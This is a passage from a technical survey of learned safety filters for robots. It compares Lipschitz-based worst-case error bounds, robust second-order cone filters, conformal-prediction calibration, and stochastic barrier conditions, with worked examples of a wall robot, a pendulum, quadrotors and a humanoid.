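Engineers can limit L̂ by spectral normalisation, but they cannot control L. Two data points can show that a proposed value of L is too small. If noise-free labels at points 5 cm apart differ by 0.1 m/s, L must be at least 2 m/s per metre. With label noise of up to η̄, only the part of the difference above 2η̄ counts towards this lower bound.

No finite log can prove that a proposed L is high enough, because the residual may change faster between the data points or beyond them. Suppose the wall robot's log ends 5 cm from the wall, and the floor steepens over those 5 cm, adding 0.2 m/s of drift. The added drift has a slope of 4 m/s per metre, but the slope between any two logged points is still below 0.5 m/s per metre.

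*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) says it is reasonable to assume that the Lipschitz constant is known, because many methods estimate it from data. However, an estimate based on the steepest slope between noise-free data points can never exceed the true constant and may be well below it. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor helps, but the size of that factor is a matter of judgement.

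An engineer who trusts the physical equations and knows the range of each parameter can derive a Lipschitz constant from them, though estimating the parameters directly may then give a tighter bound. Some errors have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, dry friction in a joint reverses direction when the joint does, so an error in the friction model can make the residual jump at zero speed.

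### Choosing a command that is safe for every possible error

The filter in Taylor and colleagues' 2020 work on uncertain actuation uses the data directly, without a network, to rule out model errors. It then chooses a command that is safe for all the errors that remain.

Write the model error at the current state x as e₀ + E·u, where e₀ is the error at zero input and E the error in the input's effect. At data point i, the robot received the command u_i, and its measured motion differed from the nominal prediction by e_i. If e₀ changes with the state at a rate of at most L₀ and E at a rate of at most L_E, then

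‖e₀ + E·u_i − e_i‖ ≤ (L₀ + L_E·‖u_i‖)·‖x − x_i‖

We write r_i(x) for the right side. The uncertainty set consists of the pairs (e₀, E) that satisfy every data point's inequality. Taylor and colleagues assume noise-free measurements. Bounded noise would add a constant to each r_i.

The filter then solves

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to (nominal prediction) + ∇h·(e₀ + E·u) ≥ −α(h) for every pair in the uncertainty set

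This contains infinitely many constraints. Taylor and colleagues use duality, a standard technique in optimisation, to replace them with one inequality and two sets of equations. Each data point receives a vector of weights λ_i, which the computer chooses together with u:

(nominal prediction) + Σ λ_i·e_i − Σ ‖λ_i‖·r_i(x) ≥ −α(h)

Σ λ_i = ∇h and Σ λ_i·u_iᵀ = ∇h·uᵀ

The result is a second-order cone program because it contains the lengths ‖λ_i‖. (The formulas here follow the convention that h is non-negative in the safe set, whereas Taylor and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

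In the wall example, the weights are ordinary numbers that add up to 1, and the weighted average of the tested commands must equal u. The first sum predicts the model error at u from the measured errors, and the second is a safety margin. For a command outside the tested range, some weights must be negative. The absolute values of the weights then add up to more than 1, which increases the margin.

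Suppose the robot tried commands of 0 and 0.5 m/s at the same distance from the wall, and the engineer assumes that a and b each change by at most 0.2 per metre. The table shows the filter's command at the wall.

| Distance of the data from the wall (cm) | Values of a still possible | Command at the wall (m/s) | True velocity there (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 to −0.15 | 0.392 | +0.01 |
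| 20 | −0.4 to 0 | 0.447 | +0.06 |
| 50 | −0.7 to 0.3 | 0.667 | +0.23 |
| 70 | −0.9 to 0.5 | 1.6 | +0.98 |
| 80 | −1 to 0.6 | none | – |

With data 80 cm away, the filter can no longer rule out a = −1, which would mean the command has no effect. Taylor and colleagues prove that, if the commands vary enough to bound the uncertainty set, the program has a solution unless some model error that has not been ruled out gives the input no effect while h falls too fast on its own. Their proof also assumes that the input has no limits, so a real drive that could not reverse at 1.6 m/s would run out of valid commands sooner.

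### The pendulum test

Taylor and colleagues tested this filter on their simulated pendulum, whose motor weakens near the upright position. The model left out this weakening and used a mass of 0.63 kg and a length of 0.63 m instead of the true 0.7 kg and 0.7 m. Together, these errors made the model overestimate the effect of torque at the upright position by more than a factor of five.

In the safety test, the safe set was an ellipse of angles and angular speeds. The data covered angles from 0 to 0.25 radians and speeds from −0.25 to 0.25 radians per second, both in steps of 0.025. This grid has 231 points, which gives 462 samples with two torques at each point and 1,386 samples with six. The pendulum started at an angle of 0.1 radians and a speed of 0.1 radians per second and ran for 10 seconds, with 100 commands a second.

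The filter using the nominal model failed to keep the pendulum safe. A filter using the true model kept it safe, as did the data-driven filter with either dataset. A similar test of stability, with 1,722 or 5,166 samples, gave the same pattern.

The dense grid explains much of this success. At the centre of a grid cell, the nearest sample with a torque of −1 newton-metre limits the error at that torque to a range of about ±0.06 radians per second squared. By comparison, the nominal model is wrong by about 3.3 at that torque near the upright position. The range widens to ±0.19 for a torque of −5 newton-metres, because an unknown change in the motor's effect matters more when the torque is larger.

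The two Lipschitz constants came from the pendulum's true mass, length and motor formula. The test therefore shows what the method can do with correct constants, but not whether an engineer could find them for a real robot. Computing time is another obstacle, because the safety test's larger dataset adds 2,772 weights to an optimisation that originally had one unknown. Taylor and colleagues expect larger problems to require splitting up the data.

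Other methods make the same kind of assumption but use less prior modelling. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2021) assumes that the equations of motion are unknown but that the Lipschitz constants of all their components are known. It also accounts for the controller holding each command until the next sample. *Robust Data-Driven Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Continuous Control Affine Systems* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2023) uses continuity assumptions to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on an unknown function, then uses these bounds to compute a set of safe inputs at each state.

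*Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (Long, Dhiman and colleagues, 2022) starts from a given error bound. It too arrives at a second-order cone program, and it also allows for errors in the barrier function and its gradient. In the wall example, the pair (b, a) has a length of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36. A filter given only this length commands 0.387 m/s at the wall, close to the required 0.375 m/s. The two speeds are this close only because the bound is exact and the true error is near the worst one it allows.

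### How much data full coverage takes

Suppose an engineer divides the range of each state variable into ten cells and wants one sample in every combination of cells. This takes 10⁴ samples for a Segway with four state variables and 10¹⁰ for a biped with ten. The table assumes 1,000 samples a second, each in a new combination.

| | Segway | Biped |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 10 |
| Motors, or independent inputs | 1 | 4 |
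| Time for one sample per cell | 10 seconds | 116 days |
| Time for enough commands to separate a and b | 20 seconds | 1.6 years |
| Largest distance to a sample at a cell's centre, with each range scaled to 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Time for one sample per cell after halving that distance | 2.7 minutes | 325 years |

A real robot would need far longer than these times, because it moves continuously and may record hundreds of samples in one cell before reaching the next. In some cells, the robot would also be falling.

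Coverage requires less data if the residual does not depend on every variable. A Segway's tilt dynamics on level ground do not depend on its position along the floor, so a grid for its tilt barrier needs only 1,000 cells. The smaller grid relies on a further assumption about the true dynamics, which would not hold on uneven ground.

The required sample density can also vary across the state space. Strong and colleagues learn the barrier function itself from samples of a state, an input and the next state. They connect neighbouring states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and make the barrier function linear on each one. At every corner, the barrier condition must hold with a margin equal to the barrier's steepest slope times the system's Lipschitz constant times the size of the triangle. Triangles can therefore be large where the condition has plenty of slack, whereas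 a method that relies on one uniform spacing needs dense samples everywhere.

The margin requires the robot to be able to move strictly inwards at the edge of the safe set, so a set whose edge the robot can only follow does not qualify. Strong and colleagues tested the method on two-dimensional systems. They note that standard triangulation becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, though recent methods can handle up to 17.

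The most effective way to reduce the data needed is to cover only the states the robot will visit. A biped that repeats one gait stays near a closed curve. Suppose that curve passes through ten cells, and the robot stays within one cell of it in each of the other nine directions. This leaves about 10 × 3⁹, or 200,000, cells, and sampling each one once would take just over three minutes. But the guarantee then depends on the robot staying in that region, and a push or an unfamiliar stepping stone could take it outside.

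### Bounds that grow with distance from the data

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, build a network with a bound that is meant to grow as the input moves away from the training data. Their starting point is a simple version of the nearest-point bound:

error ≤ 2L × (distance to the nearest training point) + (largest label noise)

The bound assumes that the true function and the network share a known Lipschitz constant L. It also omits the network's error on the labels, so it is valid only if the network fits its labels exactly.

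They tighten the bound with a network called K-DAREK, which has two stages. The first passes each input through its own small network, with limited Lipschitz constants, and adds the results to form a set of features. The second maps the features to the output with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. The knots correspond to selected training points, where the network's error can be measured. The total bound is

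(spline error) + (Lipschitz constant of the spline stage) × (first-stage error)

The spline error combines the measured errors at nearby knots with a limit on how far the true curve can bend between them. The first-stage error grows with the distance from the selected training points.

The derivation compares each stage of the network with a matching stage of the true function, so it assumes that the true function can be divided into the same stages. The first-stage term measures distance to the training data separately for each input, and the nearest values may come from different training points. For a Segway, this term could be small at a state that combines a familiar tilt with a familiar tilt rate, even if the two never occurred together in the data.

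Ataei and colleagues estimate L from the training data. To see what happens when the estimate is too low, they fitted K-DAREK to 10·cos(x) with 5 per cent noise and reduced the constant in the bound.

| Share of the estimated constant used | Test points outside the bound (%) | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 8.98 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 0.52 |

The root-mean-square error stayed at about 0.58 throughout, so one could not tell from accuracy on test data that the bound had become unreliable. Ataei and colleagues attribute the violations at the full constant to the added noise.

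A bound can also be valid but too wide to use. In a comparison on cos(x) with 1,000 samples, K-DAREK had no violations and a root-mean-square error of about 0.03, but its average bound was 2.07 for a function that only varies between −1 and 1. A Gaussian process had an average bound of 0.02, but 36 per cent of the test points fell outside its bounds. In a similar test, removing the limits on the first stage's Lipschitz constants raised K-DAREK's average bound from about 10 to 2,400 and barely changed its accuracy.

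They also tested the bounds in a barrier filter for a simulated car that had to reach a goal among other cars. Across 1,350 runs, the car collided in about 0.7 per cent with the two-layer K-DAREK and 1.3 per cent with an earlier network made entirely of splines. It got stuck in about another 3 per cent. If the worst-case bound is valid and the filter always has a solution, the filter should prevent every collision the barrier covers, so at least one assumption failed in some runs. The test also provides little evidence about data coverage, because the unknown part of the car's motion was random noise rather than a consistent error that a network could learn.

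### Keeping the robot close to its data

If a filter guaranteed that the robot stayed within a distance d of its data, the third term of the nearest-point bound would never exceed (L + L̂)·d. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a filter for a related purpose. Its barrier function is positive at states similar to those in a set of safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere.

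The demonstrations contain no unsafe states, so the method creates its own examples of unfamiliar ones:

1. Train a network to predict which actions the demonstrator would take in each state.
2. Pick a state from the data and sample random actions.
3. Keep the actions that the network considers unlikely.
4. Use a learned model of the motion to predict where each of those actions would lead after one time step, and label the resulting states as unfamiliar.

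Training then pushes the barrier function above zero on the demonstrations and below zero on the unfamiliar states. It also penalises the function for violating the barrier condition under the demonstrated actions. The filter is the usual quadratic program. Castañeda and colleagues apply it to camera images by compressing each image into a few numbers that serve as the state.

They tested it in two simulations. One had 5,000 two-second recordings of a round robot moving in a room with an obstacle. The other had 450 five-second recordings of a car in a corridor. The table gives the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. Two of the alternatives have a threshold that sets how strict they are, and the table shows their best result.

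| Filter | Robot in a room (%) | Car in a corridor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 81.0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Reject actions the demonstrator was unlikely to take | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Reject actions on which several learned models disagree | 42.9 | 78.6 |

The last row is a reason not to use disagreement between networks in place of an error bound. Rejecting unlikely actions worked better but required more intervention, probably because unusual actions do not always lead away from the data.

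Castañeda and colleagues state that the in-distribution filter has no guarantee. Training encourages the barrier condition only at a finite number of points. The filter also relies on a learned model to predict which actions keep the robot near its data, and that model is least reliable when the robot is moving away from that data. The filter can reduce how often the robot reaches states with a large error bound, but it cannot certify the distance d.

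Each method therefore replaces the missing certificate with an assumption:

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Nearest-point bound | A known Lipschitz constant for the true residual and a known limit on label noise |
| Taylor and colleagues | Known limits on how fast the model error changes with the state, no input limits, and a barrier that is valid for the real robot |
| *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* | A known Lipschitz constant for every component of the equations of motion |
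| Jin and colleagues | Continuity properties of the unknown motion |
| Long and colleagues | The error bound itself |
| Strong and colleagues | A known Lipschitz constant for the step from one state to the next |
| Ataei and colleagues | A known Lipschitz constant, bounded noise, and a true function that divides into the same stages as the network |
| Castañeda and colleagues | Accurate learned models, and a barrier condition that also holds between the training points |

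## Probabilistic guarantees from test runs and learned error distributions

An engineer who can accept a small failure rate can use a probabilistic guarantee instead of a worst-case bound. They can run the robot many times and bound the failure rate statistically, or learn the residual's probability distribution and account for it in the filter.

### Ranking whole runs

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses in control. For a learned safety filter, it takes three steps:

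1. Freeze the controller and run the robot n times, choosing starting states at random in the same way as for later runs.
2. Score each run by its largest optimistic error, the most by which the corrected prediction exceeded the true ḣ.
3. Choose a tolerated failure rate p and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − p)⌉-th smallest score as the bound, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A new run stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − p. The proof assumes only that the n + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 runs and p = 5 per cent, the bound is the largest of the 19 scores, and a new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it.

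A finite bound requires at least (1 − p)/p runs, which is 19 for 95 per cent and 99 for 99 per cent. Samples within a run depend on one another, so 19,000 samples from a single run count as one run.

Dividing the bound by γ gives a bound on depth past the wall. If the largest score in 19 runs of the wall robot is 0.07 m/s and γ = 2, the next run goes at most 3.5 cm past the wall with 95 per cent probability. The engineer can also score each run by how far it went past the wall. This requires no differentiation and never gives a larger depth bound than the first method, because each run's depth is at most its largest optimistic error divided by γ.

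The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer might have collected. Lindemann and colleagues explain that the true coverage of a particular bound follows a beta distribution. With 19 runs, there is a 13.5 per cent chance (0.9¹⁹) that more than a tenth of new runs will exceed the bound. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of new runs will exceed it, the engineer needs the largest score from 59 runs. A simpler formula in the same survey, based on Hoeffding's inequality, would require about 640 runs.

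### Adding the bound to the filter

The bound so far protects only an inflated safe set. To protect the original set, an engineer might add the bound to the filter as a margin, but this changes the filter's commands, so new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. Learning episodes cause the same kind of distribution shift.

Suppose an emergency brake stops the uncorrected wall robot at the wall in each of 19 calibration runs, and the largest optimistic error in each run is 0.3 m/s. With a margin of 0.3 m/s, the filter commands 0.3 m/s at the wall, as it did after one merged-form update, and the robot crosses the wall at 6 cm/s. The bound was meant to hold in 95 per cent of runs, but it fails in all of them.

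Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which adding the margin makes a safe system unsafe. The model is ẋ = u, the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and the barrier function is h = x, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. Robots start at random between 0 and 1. If the calibration controller always commands u = −1, every robot moves away from the edge at x = 0 and stays safe. For one-second runs and p = 5 per cent, the bound on the model error is 6.3. With this bound as the margin and γ = 2, the filter commands u = 6.3 − 2x, which drives every robot out of the safe set within 0.13 seconds.

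Their remedy is to update the margin in episodes and limit how much the error can grow from one episode to the next. In the wall example, a margin m raises the command by m and makes the optimistic error 0.2m larger. The margin must cover both the old error and this increase:

m ≥ 0.3 + 0.2m

The smallest solution is 0.375 m/s, exactly the margin the robot needs. The factor 0.2 is the size of a, so this method also assumes that the engineer knows an upper limit on how strongly the error responds to a change in the controller. On most robots, that limit must also account for the new states the changed commands lead to.

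*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same idea for a robot among pedestrians, who walk differently when the robot does. Other remedies give weaker guarantees or need information that is hard to get:

- *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) searches for a margin that recalibration would leave unchanged. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that existing work on iterative calibration proves convergence under a contraction condition, but not coverage after each update.
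- Some methods adjust the bound during operation. Their guarantees concern the long-run average failure rate, which allows a cluster of failures at the start.
- Reweighting gives more weight to old runs that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the necessary probability ratios are hard to evaluate in high dimensions, and instead starts from a known safe controller and limits how far each update moves from it. Reweighting cannot help the wall robot at all, because the old filter never commanded 0.3 m/s at the wall.

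### Testing the frozen controller

The simplest remedy is to finish all learning and tuning, freeze the filter, and count violations in new runs. If the robot left the safe set in 5 per cent of runs or more, the chance of 59 runs in a row without a violation would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. So 59 clean runs give 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 5 per cent. The test needs no Lipschitz constant, error bound or estimate of ḣ.

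The engineer can allow for a few violations by planning more runs. The table gives the number needed for 95 per cent confidence.

| Violations allowed | Runs to show a rate below 5% | Runs to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The number of runs has to be fixed in advance, and any change to the filter restarts the count. Otherwise, repeated attempts will eventually produce a pass by luck. If an engineer tests ten filters for 59 runs each, and each filter fails in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one filter completes all its runs without a failure.

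The result holds only for the tasks and starting conditions that the runs sampled. Tests on a level floor provide no evidence about slopes. A random sample can also miss rare conditions. If 2 per cent of tasks involve a ramp on which the robot always fails, a random sample of 59 tasks has a 30 per cent chance of including no ramp.

At a minute each, 59 runs take about an hour, whereas covering a biped's state space on a coarse grid would take 1.6 years. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million is still impractical, because it takes about three million clean runs. The early hardware experiments give only weak statistical guarantees. One clean run, as in the Segway tests, rules out only violation rates above 95 per cent, and five rule out only rates above 45 per cent.

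### Calibrating the bound during flight

Pan and colleagues calibrate their bound while the robot moves. Their correction is a weighted sum of the three most recent networks, each with two hidden layers of 16 units in simulation and 64 on the physical quadrotor. Once a new network takes over, the software repeats these steps:

1. At each new sample, compare the correction with a finite-difference label and record the largest gap in any component.
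2. Give the newest gap a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ between 0 and 1.
3. Take the weighted quantile at the target level as the error bound D.
4. Choose a command that satisfies the barrier condition for every error up to D.

On the physical quadrotor, the software updates D ten times a second from about one second of data. The weights favour recent samples because the wind and the network both change. But samples from one flight are not exchangeable, so the target level is met only approximately.

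The simulations with several obstacles, run ten times for each disturbance, show how close coverage came to the 60 per cent target. Coverage is the share of time that the true error was within the bound. The distances are measured from the obstacle surface and averaged over the time after the first 20 seconds. The networks trained during the run.

| Disturbance | Approximate margin: coverage (%) | Distance (m) | Derived margin: coverage (%) | Distance (m) | Worst-case margin, no learning: distance (m) |
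|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pull | 56.9 | 0.36 | 69.1 | 1.27 | 2.48 |
| Steady push | 58.0 | 0.36 | 71.7 | 1.82 | 3.65 |
| Alternating | 60.4 | 0.58 | 97.3 | 3.03 | 1.57 |

Coverage was lower at the start and approached the target after about ten seconds of data. The robot hit no obstacles with any filter in the table, even though the approximate margin failed to cover the true error about 40 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that the filter assumes that every component of the error acts in its worst direction at once. Brief errors also fade as the filter pushes the robot back.

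The filter with the approximate margin completed 60 runs in six settings, including the single-obstacle simulations, without a violation. If these runs are treated as a direct test, they give 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 5 per cent for an equal mix of those settings, provided the runs varied in the same way new ones would. This is a stronger statement about safety than the 60 per cent target provides.

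The derived margin replaces finite differences with a bound q on the error in predicted states. Pan and colleagues bound the error in the correction by

½(L_h·l_h + L_t·l_t) + (L_h + 2)·q

where L_h and L_t are the Lipschitz constants of the learned and true residuals, and l_h and l_t limit how fast the predicted and true states change. The first term dominates, which explains the large distances in the table.

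The proof compares prediction errors one unit of time apart, but the scores come from predictions over a single sampling interval, which is 0.01 seconds in simulation. A constant error of 1 m/s² changes the predicted velocity by only 0.01 m/s in that time. If neither residual varied, the formula would give a bound of 0.02 m/s², 50 times smaller than the actual error. For predictions over T seconds, the same argument gives a bound of ½T(L_h·l_h + L_t·l_t) + (L_h + 2/T)·q.

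Both margins also apply to one moment at a time, but safety requires the bound to hold throughout a flight. A 150-second flight at 100 commands a second has 15,000 steps. With 90 per cent coverage, the target on the physical quadrotor, the error would fall outside the bound at about 1,500 of them. If the failure rates of the steps are added up, guaranteeing the bound at every step with 95 per cent probability would take about 300,000 exchangeable calibration samples, but the buffer holds 120. The quadrotor sometimes flew too close to the obstacles.

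*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* makes this accumulation explicit. If each step is safe with probability at least 0.9, the guarantee for 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. Simulated robots stayed safe much more often, because the bound for each step was conservative. Guaranteeing 95 per cent safety over 20 steps requires a failure rate per step below 0.26 per cent.

### A barrier condition on the average

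The second option treats the residual as random. A gust, a swinging load or a slipping foot can make the same command in the same state produce different results. Since the controller acts at separate moments, the condition compares h at one step with its average value at the next:

E[h(next)] ≥ αh

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, not the function used in continuous time. For short steps, α corresponds to 1 − γΔt, so γ = 2 at 100 commands a second gives α = 0.98.

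A condition on the average allows rare disasters. Suppose h = 1 now, and at the next step it will be 1.1 with probability 99 per cent and −9 with probability 1 per cent. The average is 0.999, which satisfies the condition for α = 0.999. The guarantee can therefore only limit the probability of leaving the safe set. If h never exceeds M and starts at h₀, then

P(leaving within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h₀/M)·α^K

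Cosner and colleagues prove a more general version of this bound. The simple case takes three steps:

1. Define W = M − α^(K−k)·h at step k. By the barrier condition, W never rises on average. It is also never negative, because h is at most M.
2. If h is negative at any step, W is greater than M at that step.
3. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative quantity that never rises on average exceeds M at some point with probability at most its starting value divided by M. Here, that is (M − α^K·h₀)/M.

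For h₀/M = 0.9, α = 0.999 and K = 100, the bound is about 19 per cent. The table shows how quickly it grows.

| Steps | α = 0.999 | α = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 100 | 19% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 67% | Almost 100% |

The guarantee can cover only a limited time because, if arbitrarily large disturbances are possible, one will eventually push the robot out of any bounded set. The formula is also loose, since it gives 10 per cent for zero steps, when the robot is certainly still inside.

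To enforce the condition, the filter needs the average of h, which usually differs from h at the average next state. If the barrier curves downwards, random variation makes the average of h lower. If the curvature is at most λ, subtracting λ/2 times the total variance of the next state from h at the average next state gives a lower bound on the average of h. A linear barrier such as h = x needs no correction, so the wall robot's filter would use only the average residual, which a regression network trained on squared error estimates.

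### A generative model on a quadrotor

In *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023) learn the average and spread of the residual from data. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that takes the state and some random numbers and outputs a normal distribution for the residual. They run it with many sets of random numbers and combine the results into a mean and a covariance for the filter. In a simple simulation, a diffusion model, another kind of generative model, was about as accurate but nearly a hundred times slower.

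For each of two hardware experiments, the model was trained on about two minutes of flight by a human pilot. In flight, the quadrotor's onboard computer drew 200 samples from the model 100 times a second and solved the filter's optimisation problem 300 times a second.

In the first experiment, the quadrotor fell from about two metres, and the filter had to stop it before it hit the ground. Each controller was tested on at least 50 drops. The uncorrected filter failed almost immediately. The generative model and an ordinary regression network both kept the quadrotor safe and behaved almost identically, because the disturbances were nearly the same each time and knowing their spread added little.

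In the second experiment, the quadrotor carried a 0.55 kg load on a cable. The networks did not receive the load's position, so the forces on the quadrotor could differ greatly for the same input state. The quadrotor left the safe set when the filter used the regression network, but not when it used the generative model. The plots average 14 runs, and 14 runs without a violation rule out violation rates above about 19 per cent at 95% confidence.

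The exit bound adds little assurance. With the settings used in the two-second simulations, α = 0.9975 and 333 commands a second, it limits the probability of leaving the safe set only to 81 per cent, even for a quadrotor that starts at the highest possible h. The theory also fits the swinging load poorly, because the load's motion carries over from one step to the next and the average residual therefore depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

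### SHIELD on a humanoid

*SHIELD* addresses this by giving the model a short history. The robot is a Unitree G1, which is 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 40 kg and has 23 motorised joints. A separate controller makes it walk, and SHIELD adjusts only the velocity commands sent to this controller. The nominal model assumes the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity, so the residual is the tracking error.

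The researchers recorded about six minutes of obstacle-free walking for each of two controllers: Unitree's own and one they had trained by reinforcement learning. They then trained a conditional variational autoencoder to predict the distribution of the tracking error from the last four states and commands. During a run, the software proceeds as follows:

1. Find the obstacles with a laser scanner.
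2. Subtract the expected tracking error from the desired command, so that the robot follows it more closely.
3. Filter the result through the barrier condition on the average, with a correction for the spread.

The filter runs 100 times a second, while the predicted distribution updates a little less than once a second.

SHIELD uses a tighter exit bound than the one above, based on Freedman's inequality. It needs two more quantities: a limit σ on the standard deviation of h at the next step, and a limit c on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. With A = α^K·h₀ and S = σ²K, the bound is

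P(leaving within K steps) ≤ e^(A/c) · (S/(Ac + S))^((Ac + S)/c²)

For h₀ = 0.9, α = 0.999, K = 100, σ = 0.02 and c = 0.1, this gives a risk of at most 0.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent from the simpler formula with M = 1. SHIELD calculates the α that achieves a chosen risk, and recalculates α every K steps. The risks of successive periods add up, so at 1 per cent for every ten steps, the bound on the risk for the whole run reaches 100 per cent after 1,000 steps and no longer guarantees anything.

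The simulation used 100 runs of 2,000 steps each. The share of steps in violation stayed well below the chosen risk, but the two measure different things, because the risk is the probability of leaving the safe set at any point in a ten-step period.

When the physical robot followed a planned path without a filter, tracking errors caused collisions. A standard discrete-time barrier filter either let the robot hit the obstacle or made it take almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, the robot passed single and multiple obstacles without contact and avoided people outdoors. These demonstrations do not measure success rates. The theory covers a single obstacle, and the paper leaves the analysis of several to future work.

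### When the learned distribution is wrong

Both exit bounds assume the filter uses the true average and spread. SHIELD estimates σ from the largest variation in its data and c from the longest measured footstep. Its training data also come from walking without obstacles, but the filter matters most when the robot has to stop or sidestep.

The general theorem of Cosner and colleagues shows what an error in the average costs. If the condition holds only up to an error e per step, so that E[h(next)] ≥ αh − e, the simpler exit bound rises by

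(e/M)·(1 − α^K)/(1 − α)

Suppose the wall robot starts 0.9 m from the wall in a room where it can be at most 1 m away, with α = 0.999 and 100 commands a second. If the learned average is too optimistic by 0.05 m/s, e is 0.0005 m and the bound for one second rises from 19 to 23 per cent. An error of 0.2 m/s raises it to 38 per cent.

To use this formula, the engineer needs a limit on the error of the learned average at every state the robot might reach. Learning a distribution therefore still leaves the engineer without a certified bound, now for the distribution instead of the residual. The engineer can avoid this requirement for the conditions tested by freezing the whole system, including the generative model, and completing 59 runs without a failure.
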